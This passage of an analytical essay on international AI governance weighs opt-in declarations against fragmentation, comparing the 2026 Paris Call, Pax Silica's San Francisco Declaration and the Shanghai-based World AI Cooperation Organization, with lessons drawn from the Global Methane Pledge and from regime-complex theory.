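A visible refusal is also informative. Spain's list identifies 45 governments that accept a fairly detailed set of principles on military AI, and three of them, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. Under consensus rules, people outside the negotiations might never have learned that these 45 were willing to accept such principles. A future host can start from that group.

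The list does not show whether the other 40 disliked any of the 20 principles, or which ones. A United Nations vote is more informative because it separates opposition, abstention and absence, while an opt-in declaration has no equivalent of an abstention. For example, RSIS noted that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons.

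A host could fix part of this with little effort by publishing a second list of governments that are still waiting for approval at home. In the worked example, suppose that 12 of the 24 supporters of cooperation who did not sign were only waiting for approval. Moving them to the second list would raise the chance that a remaining non-signatory was an opponent from 43% to 60%. Some governments would probably use the second list to avoid admitting a refusal, so the host would need to set a deadline for their decisions.

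### Whether a refusal changes later policy

A refusal to sign can change the next summit's declaration. India left out the words that had reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. After China refused to sign in Seoul, by contrast, the hosts of the military summits produced a more concrete text in A Coruña.

There is no good public evidence that refusing one of these texts changed a government's own policy. The most suggestive case is Britain, which, as CSIS noted, renamed its AI Safety Institute within days of the Paris summit. But a refusal on Tuesday is unlikely to have caused the renaming that Friday. The government had probably planned the change already, and a growing preference for security over other subjects could explain both decisions.

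The order of events is clearer for the cyberspace call, because the Trump administration had already adopted its more aggressive cyber strategy when it declined to sign. The refusal therefore can't have caused the strategy. Jake Williams, formerly of the National Security Agency's hacking unit, told VICE News that the call was so vague that it was meaningless. If that is right, neither signing nor refusing would have required the United States to change anything.

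Better evidence would be a policy that a government planned and then dropped because it had not signed, or an internal document in which officials cited the refusal to sign as a reason to act. No example of either is publicly known for the AI summits, REAIM or the two earlier calls.

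## Weighing flexibility against fragmentation

Opt-in declarations let willing governments go ahead while the rest stay out, so several summits have produced a collection of texts with different signatories. Supporters call this flexibility, while critics call it fragmentation, meaning that the policy field has split among groups with incompatible rules or institutions. Both sides rely partly on factual claims, so evidence can settle some of the dispute.

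### The argument for flexibility

Supporters of opt-in texts reason as follows:

1. If every participant can block a text, it will ask for little more than the least willing participant accepts.
2. Willing governments can start sooner if they go ahead without the others.
3. The others can join later, once they see that the arrangement works.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons support the claim about consensus. A clear majority of states want a binding agreement, but the negotiating group can decide only by consensus. After years of meetings, the group had not agreed on a definition of the weapons, or even on whether to aim for a binding text.

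Opt-in texts can sink to the same level, however, if the host badly wants a reluctant government's signature, as India did in New Delhi.

Some historical evidence supports the claim about speed. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared two rounds of trade talks. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later round also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay.

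Delay does more harm when the subject changes quickly. A UN scientific panel reported in July 2026 that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, this length would double once or twice during an eight-month negotiation and 13 to 23 times during a 91-month one.

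A quick agreement is useful only if it produces results. The thresholds pledge had produced nothing public by the Paris summit, but Britain's safety institute was testing models within months of the Bletchley summit, before a wider group could have agreed on a treaty.

Governments often join opt-in declarations late, but the ones whose absence mattered most seldom do. The United States launched a declaration on the military use of AI in The Hague in February 2023. By that November, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China was not among the 45 countries that had joined a little earlier, according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*.

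China and India at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' costs of compliance, and both countries joined within two years. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries another reason to join. AI declarations offer no comparable payment and impose no such restriction, so a government that joins one late gains little beyond some goodwill.

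### The argument about fragmentation

Critics predict that separate groups will write incompatible standards, that governments and companies will then choose whichever standard is easiest, and that nobody will cover the risks from developers that stay outside every group.

Governments and companies commonly worry about incompatible standards. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, participants discussed how democracies could coordinate to keep AI rules from becoming a "contradictory patchwork" across America, Europe and Asia, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. A month later, as Tanner and colleagues report, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool tools for evaluating models. The Paris Call signatories looked instead to the existing international network of safety institutes, whose founders included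 the United States and Britain but not China. Two sets of testers could therefore get different results for the same model.

Different standards can still be compatible. In 2023 the United States and Singapore published a mapping between their frameworks for managing AI risk, so that a company using one could see which parts of the other it already met. Comparing frameworks in pairs gets harder as they multiply. Three frameworks require three comparisons, but ten require 45. Comparing each of the ten with a common reference would take only ten comparisons. A shared technical body can supply that reference without any government giving up its own rules.

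There is also a case for keeping several methods while nobody knows which works best. A single early standard for testing frontier models might have locked in poor tests.

Choosing the easiest available body is known as forum shopping. Contrary to the critics' prediction, the forum that suits a government need not be the one with the weakest rules. In the best-known case, the United States and other rich countries moved talks on intellectual property in the 1980s from a specialised UN agency, where developing countries resisted tougher rules, to trade negotiations, where the rich countries could offer market access in return. The resulting rules were stricter.

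A company that dislikes a voluntary declaration can decline to sign it, as Google and Meta did with the Paris Call, so it doesn't need to look for an easier one. It still has to obey the law wherever it sells its models. The danger is greater with governments, which may point to their signature on an undemanding text to deflect criticism for not signing a demanding one.

The critics' strongest point is about absent developers. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Neither government signed the Paris Call. Some American companies did, but they can withdraw at any time because the text is voluntary.

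How much a missing signatory matters depends on how much of the risk comes from it. Suppose that five developers could each cause a disaster in a given year, independently of one another, and that signing and keeping a safety agreement cuts a developer's risk of causing one by three quarters. The table compares two cases in which one of the five refuses to sign.

| Annual risk for each developer without an agreement | Total risk, nobody signs | Four sign | All five sign | Share of the possible benefit from four signatures |
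|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% each | 9.6% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 79% |
| 1% for the four signatories, 6% for the one that refuses | 9.7% | 6.9% | 2.5% | 38% |

If all five developers are equally risky, four signatures produce four fifths of the benefit. If the developer that refuses is the most dangerous, they produce less than two fifths. These numbers are invented, but the second case may be more realistic, because a developer that takes more risks has more to lose from an agreement. Customers might also move to the developer that didn't sign, which would make its absence more harmful.

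However, the gap may have a cause other than fragmentation. If the same developer refused to join a single global agreement, it would be just as uncovered. Critics need to show that a more unified system would lead the developer to join.

### Loosely linked regimes

Political scientists use "regime" for the rules and institutions that govern a subject. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor described a range from a single comprehensive regime to scattered, unconnected arrangements. They placed climate policy in between, with a UN convention alongside smaller clubs, bilateral deals, development banks and trade rules, and called it a regime complex, meaning a loosely linked set of specific regimes.

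Robert Keohane and David Victor's 2011 paper "The Regime Complex for Climate Change" argued that a regime complex, a loosely linked set of institutions, could work better than any comprehensive regime that was politically feasible. Governments differed widely in what they wanted and could deliver, and nobody knew which policies would succeed. A loose system could use different rules for different problems and change one part without reopening the rest.

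Keohane and Victor compared fragmented governance with the feasible alternative: the institution that governments would actually create, which might be weak, slow or empty. Critics often compare a messy set of declarations with a well-designed global institution instead.

Keohane and Victor proposed judging a regime complex by six qualities, rather than defending every loose arrangement: coherence, accountability, determinacy, sustainability, epistemic quality and fairness. Determinacy means that the rules are clear enough for states to know what they must do, and epistemic quality means that the rules fit scientific knowledge and can change as it does. AI declarations do badly on determinacy because much of their wording is vague. Keohane and Victor also saw little reason to expect their own example, the climate regime complex, to cut emissions fast enough.

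Cihon, Maas and Kemp considered the same question for AI and reached no firm conclusion. A central institution could be more efficient, carry more political weight and coordinate policy. It could also be slow and brittle, and it would have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. They thought being stuck with a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation.

They advised researchers to watch, as the existing bodies developed, whether their rules conflicted, whether they coordinated, and whether they were filling gaps by themselves.

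Later writers have mostly accepted that a single world body for AI is unlikely soon, but they disagree about what to do instead. Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine and colleagues, in *Global AI governance* (2024), recommended strengthening the existing "weak regime complex" by improving coordination and giving current institutions more capacity. They thought a new central institution could not overcome competition between states and disagreement over priorities.

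In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a more demanding system, in which an international organisation would certify that countries met minimum standards for supervising AI. Members would pass laws banning imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could restrict exports of AI inputs such as chips to those countries. Like the Montreal Protocol, this would make it costly to stay outside. But it depends on the countries that control chips and large markets agreeing to use that power together.

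In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body raised the question of fairness by looking at participation in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118 in none. Many of those 118 were never invited, so they didn't have the flexibility to choose among the initiatives.

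### Three groups in 2026

In November 2026, governments acted through three separate AI groups within ten days. China ratified the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November. The signatories of the Paris Call met on 9 November. On 15 November, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI supply chains.

| | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration | World AI Cooperation Organization |
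|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | 9 | 10 | 38 |
| Form | Opt-in declaration, also open to companies | Opt-in declaration | Treaty |
| Main subject | Evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Protecting technologies and infrastructure | Cooperation and capacity building, especially for the Global South |
| United States | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | No | Yes |

Pax Silica began in December 2025. Its founding signatories called a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security" in the *Pax Silica Declaration*. Ten partners joined at a summit in Washington in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, according to Tanner and colleagues.

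The United States signed the declaration in San Francisco with Britain, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The ten governments agreed on two categories to protect. One is sensitive technology, including software, materials and know-how that could give a hostile government a military advantage. The other is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

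The commitment is political. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like obligations.

Only Japan and the United Kingdom signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call. One had nine signatories and the other ten, so 17 governments signed at least one, and about 12% of them signed both.

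An overlap of two governments gives no sign that governments in one group avoid the other, because small groups rarely overlap much. If someone separately drew nine governments and ten governments at random from a pool of 90, roughly the number that signed in New Delhi, the average overlap would be one, and two or more governments would appear in both draws about 26% of the time.

Counting only the November texts also understates the connections. The Netherlands signed the Paris Call but did not sign in San Francisco, although it had joined Pax Silica in June. At least three of the nine Paris Call governments therefore belong to Pax Silica.

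### Why a treaty body is different

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the new organisation in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that twelve of the founders are Asian and ten African, and that the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia.

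Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed two weeks later, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) ("More countries sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization"). China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members in November. That matches the original 29 plus these eight and China, if the 29 did not already include China, although Stan wrote that 29 countries signed in total.

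A treaty can create a lasting organisation. Founding treaties usually set out governing bodies, voting rules and how members will share the costs, and they give the organisation the legal identity it needs to employ staff and sign contracts. An opt-in declaration leaves only its text and whatever its signatories choose to do next. The AI summits have no permanent secretariat, so each host starts again with its own officials.

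A treaty is also harder to join. China's legislature approved the agreement in a one-sentence decision, published in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) ("Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on ratifying the agreement"). China was the first country to ratify, nearly four months after the signing, according to 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* ("Foreign ministry: more countries are welcome to join the World AI Cooperation Organization"). The other signatories had announced that they intended to become full members but had not yet ratified the agreement, which is the step that binds them. The EU governments, by comparison, approved the Paris Statement in two days.

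However, a state can be legally bound to belong to an organisation without accepting any limit on the AI it builds. In 2025 Chinese officials said that each member could pursue AI development in line with its own circumstances, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Much will depend on how the organisation uses its budget and staff.

### Rivals or different purposes

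Because the three groups have different main tasks, Britain can help write tests for dangerous models, protect its chip supply and stay out of the Shanghai organisation without contradicting itself. Countries can also join more than one group. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later.

Pandaily reported that Chinese officials have presented their organisation as a "useful supplement" to the UN. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Earlier that month, all 193 UN members had met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues found that governments there ranked capacity building first, while most other participants ranked safety first. An organisation that helps poorer countries use AI therefore meets a demand that the Paris Call barely addresses.

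There is stronger evidence of rivalry between Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the San Francisco signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. According to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), American officials at the G7 summit discussed letting only "trusted partners" abroad use the most powerful American models, while China invited every country to join its organisation and promoted cheap or free models. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology, so they are competing for partners even where the formal purposes of their groups differ.

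Pax Silica also reaches beyond supply chains. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a declaration at its June summit committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). The Paris Call's signatories want a predictable regulatory framework and strict compliance with safety standards. A government could support both positions by regulating lightly but firmly. This would be harder if one of Pax Silica's working groups recommended dropping a test that the Paris Call framework required.

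Commitments may also conflict over what information to publish. Paris Call signatories promised to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, while the San Francisco signatories promised to protect sensitive knowledge. Britain and Japan have made both promises and will have to decide which test results are sensitive. If they follow the broader American idea of what needs protection, the public repository planned in Paris could be nearly empty.

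So far this is only a possibility, because no public rule in either group contradicts one in the other. The Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration look mostly complementary. Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation seem to compete for influence, though their memberships can overlap.

### Evidence from the Global Methane Pledge

The AI groups are too young to show how opt-in agreements develop over several years. The Global Methane Pledge, which the United States and the European Union launched at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021, has a longer record. Participants promised to work together to cut human-caused methane emissions by at least 30% from 2020 levels by 2030. The target is collective, so no country has to make a particular cut.

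The pledge grew much as its supporters had hoped, from more than 100 countries at the start to nearly 160 participants by 2025. Australia, a large coal and gas exporter, stayed out at first and joined in 2022 after a change of government. But China, India and Russia, three of the world's largest emitters, did not join, and the participants produce only about half of human-caused methane emissions.

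The results are much weaker than the membership figures. In its *Global Methane Status Report* (2025), the UN Environment Programme found that methane emissions were still rising and projected that, under existing laws, they would be about 5% above the 2020 level in 2030. If countries fully carried out the plans they had submitted by mid-2025, emissions would instead fall to about 8% below the 2020 level, little more than a quarter of the promised cut.

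The forecast for 2030 was lower than earlier ones, partly because of new rules on waste in Europe and North America. Slower growth in natural gas markets also lowered it, but had little to do with the pledge. It is hard to know how many of the new plans governments would have written without the pledge.

Whether a country had signed the methane pledge was a poor guide to its policy in both China and the United States. China published a national plan on methane in 2023 without joining the pledge, although the plan set no overall target for cutting emissions. The United States helped found the pledge, but in 2025 Congress cancelled the rule that implemented a fee on excess methane from oil and gas companies.

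The Global Methane Pledge fell far behind its target, even though methane should be an easier subject than frontier AI for an opt-in agreement. A tonne of methane avoided in Norway helps as much as one avoided in Russia, so an agreement brings some benefit even if only some countries join. With AI, much of the danger could come from one developer outside the group. Methane emissions can also be measured in tonnes, and satellites can detect large leaks in countries that would rather not report them.

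Outsiders can tell that it is behind, which is one clear advantage it has over most AI declarations. Its founders set a numerical target, a baseline and a date, so UN researchers could calculate the gap.

### Four tests for judging a case

Four questions can help determine whether a set of voluntary declarations is flexible or merely fragmented, but each has an easy answer that can mislead.

| Question | Convincing evidence | Misleading evidence |
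|---|---|---|
| Do later texts build on earlier ones? | Signatories carry out or extend a specific earlier task | A list of earlier meetings |
| Do technical bodies span the groups? | Experts from several groups use the same tests or definitions | Officials from different groups attend a conference together |
| Do the missing governments join? | The governments whose absence mattered most sign without a large loss of content | The total number of signatories rises |
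| Is the promised work done? | A published result, budget or rule that outsiders can check | An announcement that work will begin |

According to the Government of the Netherlands, signatories of the Paris Call named five earlier efforts, including the G7's Hiroshima process on advanced AI, the company commitments from Seoul and a September 2026 meeting of the UN Security Council. They also planned to build their evaluation framework on existing ones. This is better than in New Delhi, where the signatories mentioned no earlier summit, but they will have built on earlier work only if they produce the framework. Even the G7 has trouble with continuity. Its digital ministers' meeting coincided with an update to the Hiroshima reporting framework in May 2026, but the leaders did not refer to the process in their texts a month later, Tanner and colleagues note.

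The network of safety institutes does best on the question about technical bodies. Nine countries and the EU founded it in 2024. Eight of those countries (Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the Paris Call, the San Francisco Declaration or both, while Kenya signed neither. The network could therefore give both groups of signatories the same tests, even though only two governments signed both texts. Its link to the Shanghai organisation is much weaker because China was not a founder of the network. The UN's scientific panel has a wider reach, with 40 members from every region, but it assesses evidence and doesn't test models.

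Apart from the New Delhi Declaration, no initiative has yet brought in the governments it most lacks. Pax Silica added ten partners in June, and the Shanghai agreement gained eight signatures in two days in July, but neither the United States nor China has joined a group led by the other. The New Delhi Declaration spans the rival groups, since MeriTalk reported that the United States, Britain, China, Iran and Russia all signed it. But it is only a partial success because India gave up so much content to get those signatures.

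It is too early to say whether the November signatories will do what they promised. Outsiders can judge the Paris Call by whether the public repository and the common framework appear, and the Shanghai organisation by whether it gains more ratifications, a budget and working projects.

Some of Pax Silica's plans have money attached, which makes them easier to check. In March 2026 the US State Department announced that it planned to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund. It later offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent. As of 17 November, it also could not confirm that anyone had won the Panama contract. Helberg has called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international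 bureaucracy", and a working system in the Panamanian ports would be good evidence for that description.
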